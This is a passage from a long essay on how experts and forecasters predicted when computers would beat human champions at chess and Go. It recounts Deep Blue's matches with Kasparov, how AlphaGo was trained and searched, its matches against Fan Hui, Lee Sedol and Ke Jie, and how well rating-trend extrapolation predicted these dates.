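Famous quotations give a distorted picture of expert judgment, because a forecast usually becomes famous by being bold and then failing. In the Edmonton poll, Hsu's answer of 1994 alone would make specialists look too optimistic, and Levy's 2014 would make them look too pessimistic, but the median was wrong by only about three years. The poll is also biased, since people who attend a computer chess championship probably take chess computers more seriously than most, but nobody selected its answers for their boldness.

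Forecasts about AI in general have the same problem. Muehlhauser looked up the original sources of many of them and concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. He doubts that one of the best-known quotations is accurate. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", which Minsky denied saying. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel around the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky was certainly an optimist, since he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

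Muehlhauser also questions whether Simon was predicting human-level AI when he wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within 20 years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser's doubt comes from Simon's added remark that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. That remark is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because comparative advantage is about relative cost, and a machine may be able to do a job that a person still does more cheaply.

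A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field believed. Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human intelligence.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Two years after the Life article, nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, reprinted the results and themselves described machines as "still remote" from thought as complex as a human's. The survey had no question about confidence, so those who said 20 years may have been sure or guessing.

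A collection of forecasts can look broad and still be one-sided. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews. He adds that the vast majority of early AI papers gave no date.

The optimists also failed to convince many people who heard them. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the 1950s, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He set no deadline, so he could not lose. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

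### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue grew out of a chip that Hsu began designing in 1985, when he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. The chip only generated chess moves, but did so ten times as fast as the 64 chips in Hitech. With three other students, he turned it into a machine called ChipTest and then into Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second. Hsu and two of those students moved to IBM to build a successor.

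A general-purpose computer searched the first few turns and passed the resulting positions to the special chips, which searched further. This made good use of the chips because most positions in a search are in the last few turns. If each turn has six times as many positions as the one before, the last four turns contain more than 99.9% of the total. By 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chips on 30 processors, according to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), or 512 chips on 32, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). Both sources give a speed of about 200 million positions a second.

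The machine searched some lines more deeply than others. For ChipTest, Hsu had invented a rule called singular extension, which makes the machine look further ahead whenever one side has only one good reply. For example, a player who is about to lose a trapped bishop has fewer and fewer good replies as the loss approaches, so the machine follows that line until the bishop is captured.

The team set many of Deep Thought's evaluation weights automatically. They assumed that a master's move usually led to a better position than the alternatives would have, and a program looked for the set of about 120 weights that best fitted the moves chosen in 900 games between masters. This took a few days, whereas adjusting the weights one at a time would have taken years. From August 1996, the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full time testing the 1997 machine and improving its chess knowledge.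 Other grandmasters played practice games against it, and the team prepared a large store of opening moves.

Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, discuss whether speed or knowledge made the difference between the matches of 1996 and 1997. Simon and Munakata credit knowledge. Deep Blue had become only twice as fast, and with four or five moves to consider at each turn after pruning, that adds less than half a turn of lookahead:

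log 2 / log 4.5 = 0.46

They thought speed mattered less than the machine's new ability to weight a feature differently in different kinds of position, so a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. This is plausible, but they may have underestimated the value of speed. In the 1970s, programmers found that each extra turn of search added about 200 rating points, which would make 0.46 of a turn worth about 90. Kasparov's score in 1996 corresponds to a lead of 120 points. Speed could therefore have closed much of the gap, unless extra depth is worth less at the highest level. Speed is a weaker explanation for why the grandmasters who watched thought the machine's style had changed.

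### The matches of 1996 and 1997

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov won three of the remaining five games, drew two and took the match 4–2. That year McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Before the rematch in New York in May 1997, most experts predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commented on the games for the audience, expected him to win "quite easily".

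| Game | Kasparov's colour | Result | Score (Kasparov–Deep Blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Kasparov won | 1–0 |
| 2 | Black | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3 | White | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | Black | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | White | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | Black | Deep Blue won | 2½–3½ |

Kasparov's plan was to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes, much as Levy had done in Toronto. It worked in game 1. In game 2 he again chose a closed position, where pawns block the lines and computers usually play badly, but Deep Blue slowly outplayed him. At the critical moment it was about to make a queen move that won material, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return. After about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, it chose a quiet bishop move that kept the advantage and denied him that play. Kasparov said that only the best players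 in the world could have found the move.

Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position he could have drawn. Chess fans on the internet discovered overnight that he had a perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape. His assistants waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had had a glass of wine. A draw would have made the final score 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same. But they might well have changed too, since Kasparov later wrote that game 2 had ruined his concentration for the rest of the match. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he missed at least one win in game 4.

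Game 6 lasted less than an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely played, and made a well-known mistake on his seventh move. Schaeffer and Plaat think he simply played two standard moves in the wrong order. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

### The logs and the third match

After game 3, Kasparov suggested that a person might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves in game 2. He could not understand how a machine that found the bishop move could then overlook an "easy" draw. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find the consequences of the bishop move, but not quite far enough to find the perpetual check. The draw was also not so easy to find, since Kasparov had overlooked it himself. Nobody has produced real evidence of cheating.

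During the match, IBM refused Kasparov's request for printouts of the machine's analysis. Benjamin said that nobody would expect a human player to reveal his thoughts halfway through. McDermott compared the request to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. This was a fair reason to wait until the match was over, but accounts differ about what happened then. According to Hoekenga, IBM handed over the printouts the day after the match. Kasparov wrote in Time later that month that he still did not have the complete set. Both may be right if IBM gave him only part of the record at first.

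Kasparov also objected that IBM was his opponent, the organiser and the sponsor. Schaeffer and Plaat accept that this was a poor arrangement, since IBM paid even the neutral officials, but note that it had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

Kasparov demanded a third match that autumn, with ten games over 20 days, an independent organiser and all the prize money for the winner. He also wanted to see the logs of ten other Deep Blue games beforehand. IBM declined and retired the machine. The company estimated that it had already gained $500 million worth of free publicity, so it had much more to lose than to gain from another match.

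### Wrong about the date, the method or the meaning

Simon and Newell's date was by far the furthest off, and they also misjudged the method, because Simon had expected a program that searched selectively, as people do. Deep Blue won much as Hsu and colleagues had expected, through special chips and very fast search, with help from better evaluation. Their date was too early partly because the machine took longer to build than they had planned. It was also slower, beating Kasparov with a fifth of the billion positions a second they had promised. Kasparov had told them privately that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

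Jonathan Schaeffer made the opposite mistake about method. In a 1991 panel statement collected by Levinson and colleagues, he wrote that conventional techniques would fail to beat the champion "for a long time to come". He thought that even a machine 1,000 times as fast would not understand some positions. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, and it won six years later. It still had blind spots, but Kasparov did not exploit them often enough. The chess writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg, whom Winter quotes, had been more careful in 1963. They expected humans to keep the title for "centuries", but only if there were no "fantastic superspeed electronic brain".

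Kasparov misjudged when a computer would beat the world champion because he misunderstood what such a win would show about the machine. In 1989 he argued that a computer capable of it would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible. Like Dreyfus, he thought machines could not play champion chess because it required human abilities.

Other forecasters understood what a computer's victory over the world champion would mean, even though they misjudged when it would happen. Hsu and colleagues, who predicted it too early, wrote that the result would not reveal whether machines can think. Tony Marsland, who in 1991 allowed 25 years for a computer to win a 12-game match, compared the champion's coming defeat to the time when trains began to outpace runners.

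## Forecasts of a computer Go champion, and AlphaGo

The best-known forecast of a computer Go champion was about 80 years too late, while the best-known forecast for chess was 30 years too early. Eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, saying it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than 19 years later.

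### From a hundred years to ten

Hut argued that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That argument was about how weak the programs were, not how fast they would improve. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game. The article estimated that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 turns ahead. Fotland instead gave his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, which cut the moves it considered from about 200 to between 5 and 10.

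In a 2016 piece carried by the Deccan Herald, the article's author called Hut's view the prevailing wisdom of 1997. People who bet on the question that summer were much more optimistic. *Re: Computers and games* (Finney, 1997) reported that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. Their median date was therefore before 2020, probably by only a few years.

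The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered a prize of NT$40 million, worth well over $1 million, for a program that could beat a top professional. According to Smart Games, Fotland's website, the program had to win a best-of-seven match by the end of 2000. It first had to beat strong young players with fewer and fewer handicap stones. *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, on computer-go.info, describes the last attempt, in which the championship winner, Wulu, played three local youngsters with a nine-stone handicap and lost every game. The New York Times had joked that programmers wanted the offer extended "for another century or two". AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016.

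David Levy, who won the 1968 chess wager, was also too pessimistic about Go. In *The Games Computers Play*, written for HuffPost UK a month before the Lee match, he admitted that for two decades he had predicted a champion program in about 2035. He gave the usual reasons, that Go has too many possible moves and that strong players cannot explain their judgement to programmers. AlphaGo did not need such explanations because it learned from players' moves. Levy also recalled an article in which he had correctly predicted 1997 for chess, but he did not mention that he had answered 2014 in the 1989 Edmonton poll.

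Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted the date much more accurately. In 2007 he said that a machine would reach world champion level at Go within ten years, and AlphaGo did. But he was wrong to expect that it would use essentially the brute-force approach that had worked in chess. AlphaGo examined only about 60,000 positions a second, over 3,000 times fewer than Deep Blue.

Rémi Coulom, who introduced Monte Carlo tree search with Crazy Stone, had a better method but made a less accurate forecast. When Wired asked him in 2014 when a program would win without a handicap, he guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. He had good reason to be cautious, because programs still needed a handicap of about four stones. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that Zen had beaten a top professional with the same handicap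 two years earlier, in March 2012.

Unless a row lists a different event, the event in the table is a computer beating a top professional in an even match. Go has no single world champion, so the table uses the date of AlphaGo's victory over Lee, 2016. If only a win over the top-ranked player counted, the date would be 2017, which would still fit Hsu's forecast.

| Forecaster | Made | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
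|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | from the mid-1990s | about 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late |
| Hut | 1997 | perhaps 2097 or later | 2016 | about 81 years too late |
| Foresight Exchange | 1997 | 60% chance before 2020 | 2016 | – |
| Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | 2016 | none |
| Coulom (any even win over a professional) | 2014 | about 2024 | 2015 | 9 years too late |

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had believed such a win to be at least a decade away. Of the three works they cited, only the Wired article was recent. The other two dated from 2000 and 2002, when a win was in fact at least a decade away.

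### The bet between Tromp and Cook

In 1997 Darren Cook, a British software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch player ranked one level below 1 dan, thought the answers were too optimistic. According to the website computer-go.info, he wondered whether people would give the same answers with $1,000 at stake, and offered to bet that he would not lose a ten-game match to a program before 2011. Cook accepted.

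Unlike Levy's wager, this one had written terms, but the two men had to renegotiate them. The original wording allowed any program on any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site. By 2010 that could have meant a large cluster of machines, so they agreed to limit the hardware's value to $5,000. They later agreed that Cook could use a remote computer after the first two games. They also replaced the original ten games with up to seven, scheduled in London from 28 to 31 December 2010, the last four days before the deadline. Each side had 90 minutes per game, then five minutes for every 20 moves.

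Like Levy, Tromp had improved since making the bet, and by 2010 he was a strong European 2 dan. Cook also could not get the best program, Zen, because its author did not want it to take part. In a forum poll, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters backed Tromp and seven backed the computer. Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0. The British Go Association calls this a best-of-five match, but a best-of-five would have ended at 3–0, so the seven-game schedule fits the score better.

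*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp then played Zen from 13 to 18 January 2012 and lost 3–1. He lost just over a year after his deadline, whereas Levy had stayed unbeaten for 11 years after his. Zen might also have beaten Tromp in 2010, when it was already ranked 3 dan on KGS, a popular Go server, though KGS ranks were easier to earn than European ones. A reader of the 2012 article equated 5 dan on KGS with 3 dan in Europe, which would have made the Zen of 2010 slightly weaker than Tromp.

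Go programs improved this quickly because of a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, which could make good use of faster processors. According to computer-go.info, extra speed did little for the best programs before 2006 because their algorithms could not use it well. The 2012 article called this disappointing, because its author had hoped that strong Go programs would reveal how people think. It suggested that the existing version of Zen might become world champion with a few orders of magnitude more computing time. Readers pointed out that Zen also contained a lot of hand-written Go knowledge, including patterns and special code for certain kinds of fight.

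### How AlphaGo learned

AlphaGo kept the tree search but replaced most of the hand-written knowledge with neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. DeepMind trained the networks in three stages, which Silver and colleagues describe in detail.

The first network, called a policy network, gives every legal move a probability. Its input is a stack of 48 grids the size of the board, showing features such as the colour of each stone and how many empty points adjoin its group. DeepMind took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, set aside one million for testing, and trained the network on the rest. (Levy's article gives the total number of positions as more than 300 million.) For each position, training adjusted the network's weights to raise the probability of the move the human had played. This took about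 three weeks on 50 graphics processors, or GPUs, which are chips that do many calculations at once.

The most accurate version predicted the human's move in 57% of the test positions, compared with 44% for the best previous program from another group. But it was too slow to be useful, because it took 55 milliseconds to average its answers over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. The version DeepMind chose for matches took 5 milliseconds and was right 55% of the time. A program using the slower version won only 5% of games against one using the faster version.

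In the second stage the network improved by self-play, meaning that it trained on games it played against earlier versions of itself. If it won a game, training made all the moves it had played slightly more probable, and if it lost, slightly less:

change in weights ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, ρ stands for its weights, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some good moves in lost games became less probable, but over many games they appeared more often in wins. After playing 1.28 million games in one day, the network beat the original network in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move.

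The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Nobody had managed to write this kind of evaluation function by hand. DeepMind first trained the network on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and used one position from each. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the error was almost the same on new positions (0.234) as on training positions (0.226).

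### How the networks guided the search

Like Crazy Stone, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position, preferring moves with good averages and giving a bonus to those it had seldom tried. In AlphaGo the bonus also depended on the policy network. In simplified form:

score = Q + P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.40, nine earlier visits and an average of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.40/10 = 0.14. Move B has a probability of 0.20, one earlier visit and an average of 0.05, so its score is 0.05 + 0.20/2 = 0.15. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher average so far. The full formula also multiplies the second term by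 a factor that grows as the search goes on, so the search eventually tries some moves to which the network gives a very low probability.

When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a game played out to the end by a much simpler and faster policy. If the network estimated +0.30 but the fast game ended in a loss, the position scored 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. AlphaGo then updated the averages for every move that had led to that position. At the end of the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

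AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained on human games, although the self-play version was stronger. A search needs alternatives to compare, and Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to concentrate on a single best one.

DeepMind measured what each part added by removing parts and playing the resulting programs against one another on the same hardware.

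| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without the fast games | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1929 |

The policy network made the largest difference, 813 points. The value network was the newest part, but AlphaGo without it was still almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone. The losses can't be added together, because each part depends on the others.

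These figures also show how wrong Hsu was about the method. The complete program on a single machine used 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs. A version spread over many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, gained 250 points. Adding over 50% more hardware to that version gained only another 28. Extra computing during the game could not have made up for the loss of the policy network. However, Hsu was right that Go would need a lot of computing, since evaluating the networks took far more work per position than evaluating the formulas in earlier programs.

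### The secret match with Fan Hui

The version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games, the first by 2½ points and the others by resignation. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace, but the two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

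DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo*. On 22 December 2015, when a program had already beaten a professional but the result was not yet public, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether a program would do so in 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast rose from 30% to 90% once the Fan Hui result was known. The initial 30% was much more optimistic than Coulom's forecast of ten years, though it looks poor in hindsight. If a program has an even chance of winning within ten years, and the same chance each year, its chance in any one year is under 7%.

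Fan and the referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, had both expected Fan to win. Manning told Nature that Go players had thought a program of professional strength was about ten years away. *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, in Scientific American, reprinted the interviews. Fan said that AlphaGo was "like a wall" and that it never got tired or wanted too badly to win.

### What people expected in Seoul

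AlphaGo's next opponent was Lee Sedol, a professional 9 dan with 18 international titles. Google DeepMind (2016) scheduled five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March. Most Go players expected Lee to win. In a forum poll that began in January, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 71% of 113 voters chose Lee, 20% chose AlphaGo, and the rest thought it too close to call. More than a quarter of the voters expected Lee to win 5–0.

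Lee Sedol doubted that AlphaGo was as strong as he was, and in February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. The day before the match, after hearing how the program worked, he said that he might not win all five games. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. The challenge shocked her at first, but she changed her mind after learning more about the program.

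Jonathan Schaeffer, who had once expected that conventional chess programs would not beat the champion for a long time, now favoured the human at Go. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and thought it might beat the best players "within a year or two". Deep Blue's predecessors had begun to beat grandmasters eight years before Kasparov lost, so he was already allowing for much faster progress than in chess. But AlphaGo gained experience much faster than a child, since its policy network had played more games in one day than a person could in a lifetime.

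Forecasters with no special knowledge of Go did better. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd answering *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) began to favour AlphaGo on 9 February. On the day before the match it gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance, as did the crowd on Metaculus. Good Judgment Open lists a final forecast of 98%, but that dates from 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won at least two games. Individual forecasters disagreed widely, and one on Good Judgment Open thought there was a 65–75% chance that Lee would win all five games. A 70% chance of that would require a 93% chance of winning each game.

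### What the Fan Hui games showed

The games with Fan were strong evidence that AlphaGo could beat professionals, but not that it could beat Lee. Kierulf (2016), in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, reviewed the games using professional commentaries. He concluded that Fan had made mistakes Lee would avoid, and that AlphaGo sometimes followed standard patterns that did not suit the rest of the board. He was confident that the October version was weaker than Lee.

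The ratings support him. DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan at 3140, on a scale that put Fan at 2908. Lee's rating was then about 3500. A gap of 360 points gives the weaker side an expected score of 0.11 per game, and therefore about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. The estimate is rough, since only ten games against one person linked the program's rating to human ones. But even a rating 200 points higher would have been below Lee's.

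The harder question was how much AlphaGo could improve in five months. Training all its networks had taken about a month, so DeepMind had time to repeat the training several times. Kierulf listed other possible improvements, such as more self-play positions, more computing power and a better balance between the value network and the fast games. He also noticed that Google had chosen both the opponent and the date, which suggested confidence. He still thought Lee would win the match, but lose a game or two.

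Someone who knew all this and considered any gain from 0 to 600 points equally likely would have given AlphaGo a 40% chance of being stronger than Lee Sedol by March, since it needed 360 points to catch him. Hajin Lee's 50% looks reasonable by comparison, and the players who were sure Lee Sedol would win 5–0 look badly overconfident. DeepMind later estimated that the March version was nearly 600 points stronger than the October one.

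An earlier sign came in December 2014, when several of AlphaGo's developers published a network that predicted expert moves with 55% accuracy. A contributor to the January forum discussion recalled that players had been sceptical about what this meant for playing strength, which was understandable because predicting a strong player's usual moves is not the same as winning. But the 2016 paper shows that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in strength, at least when they did not slow the network down too much.

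### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo won the first three games and the match.

| Game | Date (March 2016) | Lee's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Black | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | White | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Black | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | White | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Black | AlphaGo | 280 |

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in game 2, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally make this kind of move on the fourth line, because on the fifth it lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. Some commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan professional, called it creative, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

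DeepMind reported that the policy network had given move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because the probability only determined how soon the search would try the move. With the settings used against Fan, an untried move with that probability would have a bonus of about 0.16 after 100,000 simulations, enough for the search to try it if the other moves have similar averages. Once the search had tried the move, the results counted for more than how likely a human was to play it.

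In game 4 the same weighting may have hurt AlphaGo. On move 78 Lee placed a stone between two of Black's in the centre. AlphaGo had also given this move about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, so it had probably analysed the move very little. It answered badly but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several pointless moves and resigned. DeepMind had programmed the version that played Fan to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%.

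Forecasters had by then become too confident in AlphaGo. After Lee lost the first two games, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* lists a forecast of 25%, or about 9% per game if his chances were the same in each. Game 5 was close, and the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016).

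### Ke Jie

Lee was one of the greatest players of his time, but the top-ranked player in 2016 was Ke Jie of China, who was 19 when he played AlphaGo at Wuzhen in May 2017 (Hayward, Lu and Müller, 2017, *UAlberta-spawned AlphaGo program takes on world's top player*). Few people still expected a human to win. A new version of AlphaGo had already played 60 anonymous games online, mostly against leading professionals, and won them all. A few days after those games, Metaculus opened the question *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), and forecasters put the chance at 1%.

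Ke lost 3–0. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this does not mean that he nearly won, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning and would give up points to make a small lead safer.

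## Whether rating trends predicted the dates better than experts

Nearly all the forecasts described so far rested on judgements of how well the programs played and what they still lacked. Another method, trend extrapolation, estimates a date by extending measured past progress into the future. The best-known example for chess is Ray Kurzweil's prediction in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would be champion by 1998. He later said he had noticed that the best programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly moved. Deep Blue won in 1997, so his prediction was closer than the Edmonton poll's median of about 2000.

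### A line through three machines

Three programs about 11 years apart make a simple test. Mac Hack had an American rating of 1239 early in 1967. For 1978 the nearest figure is 2050, which a chart by Daniel Kopec and Ivan Bratko gave to Chess 4.9, a slightly later version of the program that Levy beat in Toronto. Regan, who reports that chart, gives 2552 for Deep Thought, the machine that beat Levy in 1989. The straight line that best fits the three points is

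rating = 1947 + 59.7 × (year − 1978)

The trend reaches Levy's rating of 2380 in 1985 and Kasparov's peak of 2851 in 1993. The table also shows forecasts based on only two of the machines.

| Machines used | Points gained per year | Reaches Levy (2380) | Reaches Kasparov (2851) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 and 1978 | 74 | 1982 | 1989 |
| All three | 60 | 1985 | 1993 |
| 1978 and 1989 | 46 | 1985 | 1996 |
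| Actual match victory | – | 1989 | 1997 |

The predicted date for Levy is more accurate than it looks, since a program could probably have beaten him before 1989. The dates for Kasparov are all one to eight years too early. The trend through the last two machines gives the best date and almost exactly Kurzweil's rate, but a forecaster in 1989 would have needed a reason to ignore the first. The trend through all three is off by four years, slightly more than the Edmonton median.

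The ratings are also uncertain. Regan counts only a few hundred games between people and computers under standard tournament conditions in 40 years, and at most a dozen for each major version of a machine. To get more out of so few games, he rates the moves instead of the results, comparing them with the choices of Rybka 3, a strong later program. His estimate for Chess 4.7 in the Toronto match is 2120, plus or minus 490. An error that large in the middle point would move both of the three-machine dates by nearly three years. Converting Levy's and Kasparov's ratings to the American scale, the scale used for Mac Hack's rating, makes the dates about a year later.

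### What a forecaster could plot in 1968

When McCarthy and Levy made their bet in 1968, only one chess program had a meaningful published rating, so nobody could extrapolate a trend. Levy himself had no international rating because FIDE had not yet adopted the Elo system.

Later writers have assigned ratings to older programs, but on weak evidence. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, puts the best machine of 1956 at 800, the level of a beginner. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, reports that it could find no source for his early figures. It also found a 2002 chart that puts some machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before anyone ran a complete chess program on a computer. A line through Mac Hack's rating reaches Levy's in 1993 if it starts from 800 in 1957, but in 2048 if it starts from 1000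 in 1950.

Two more years of data would have improved the forecast, though partly by luck. ChessBase rates the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400. Extending the line from Mac Hack through that figure puts Levy's defeat in 1988 and that of a champion of Bobby Fischer's strength in 1996, each within a year of the actual date. But "roughly 1400" could also mean 1350, which would move the dates to 1998 and 2009, or 1450, which would move them to 1983 and 1989.

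McCarthy could at least have used ratings to work out how fast programs had to improve for him to win the bet. To get from 1239 to 2380 by August 1978, they had to gain almost 100 points a year. They gained about 74. That was nearly twice the average of 38 points a year between 1957 and 2019 that Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

### Depth, speed and strength

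Extending a line through past ratings assumes that whatever raised them will continue. Chess programmers had a better basis for prediction because they could measure how much strength a program gained from searching further. Ken Thompson had his program Belle play copies of itself that searched to different depths, then converted the scores into rating gaps. Belle gained about 200 points for each extra turn of search. Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon later repeated the experiment at greater depths and found that the gains shrank beyond seven turns.

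If each extra turn takes six times as much computing, 200 points per turn works out as

200 / log₁₀ 6 = 257 points for each tenfold increase in speed

Neil Thompson of MIT and his co-authors found nearly the same figure with a different method. They compared the ratings and speeds of 31 chess programs over six decades and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. The Deep Blue team assumed 200 when it planned its hardware. So by the 1980s, programmers could estimate the speed needed to beat the champion, and chip designers could estimate when that speed would be affordable.

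Specialists who did these experiments still disagreed. After many games between versions of the same programs, Hans Berliner and three co-authors concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". They noted that projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gains. The same year, Hsu and colleagues projected that a machine looking 14 or 15 turns ahead would reach a rating of 3400, several hundred points above any human. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers.

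Deep Blue fell between the two projections. It was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought. At 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, that should have added 485 points and brought its rating to about 3040. Regan estimated its rating from its moves in the 1997 match at 2850, plus or minus 190, so 3040 is at the top of his range. The shortfall fits the shrinking gains that Condon and Thompson had found. Games between copies of one program may also exaggerate the value of depth, because the deeper copy searches everything the shallower one does and a little more, while a human opponent notices different things.

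### How much of the trend was computing power

If chess strength depended almost entirely on computing power, forecasting when a machine would become champion would have been little harder than forecasting the price of chips. Thompson and colleagues report that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in chess ratings, and they attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, such as better algorithms. This split overstates the role of computing power. Computing power and algorithms both improved steadily for 60 years, so much of the gain from better algorithms looks like an effect of faster machines when ratings are plotted against computing power.

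Their own check supports this doubt. When they compared changes from one program to the next instead of overall levels, the gain per tenfold increase in computing fell from 242 points to 93, and computing explained only 3% of the variation. They call this a severe test, since programmers may need years to make good use of new hardware. To show that computing causes strength, they rely mainly on engineers' experiments, like Belle's. Those experiments show that speed matters, but not how much of 60 years of progress came from computing.

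Other evidence suggests that better algorithms account for a large part of the improvement. Regan describes a match in which a chess program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times as fast. At 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, the older program's hardware advantage was worth about 410 points, so ten years of better software must have been worth more than that. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite an experiment suggesting that modern software on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. A forecast based only on chip prices would have left out this progress.

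### Which machines belong on the line

Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine that played a handful of public games. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has tested ordinary programs against one another since the 1980s, over thousands of games on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the resulting ratings to look for sudden jumps, measuring each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If programs normally gain 50 points a year and one appears 200 points above the trend, that is a four-year jump.

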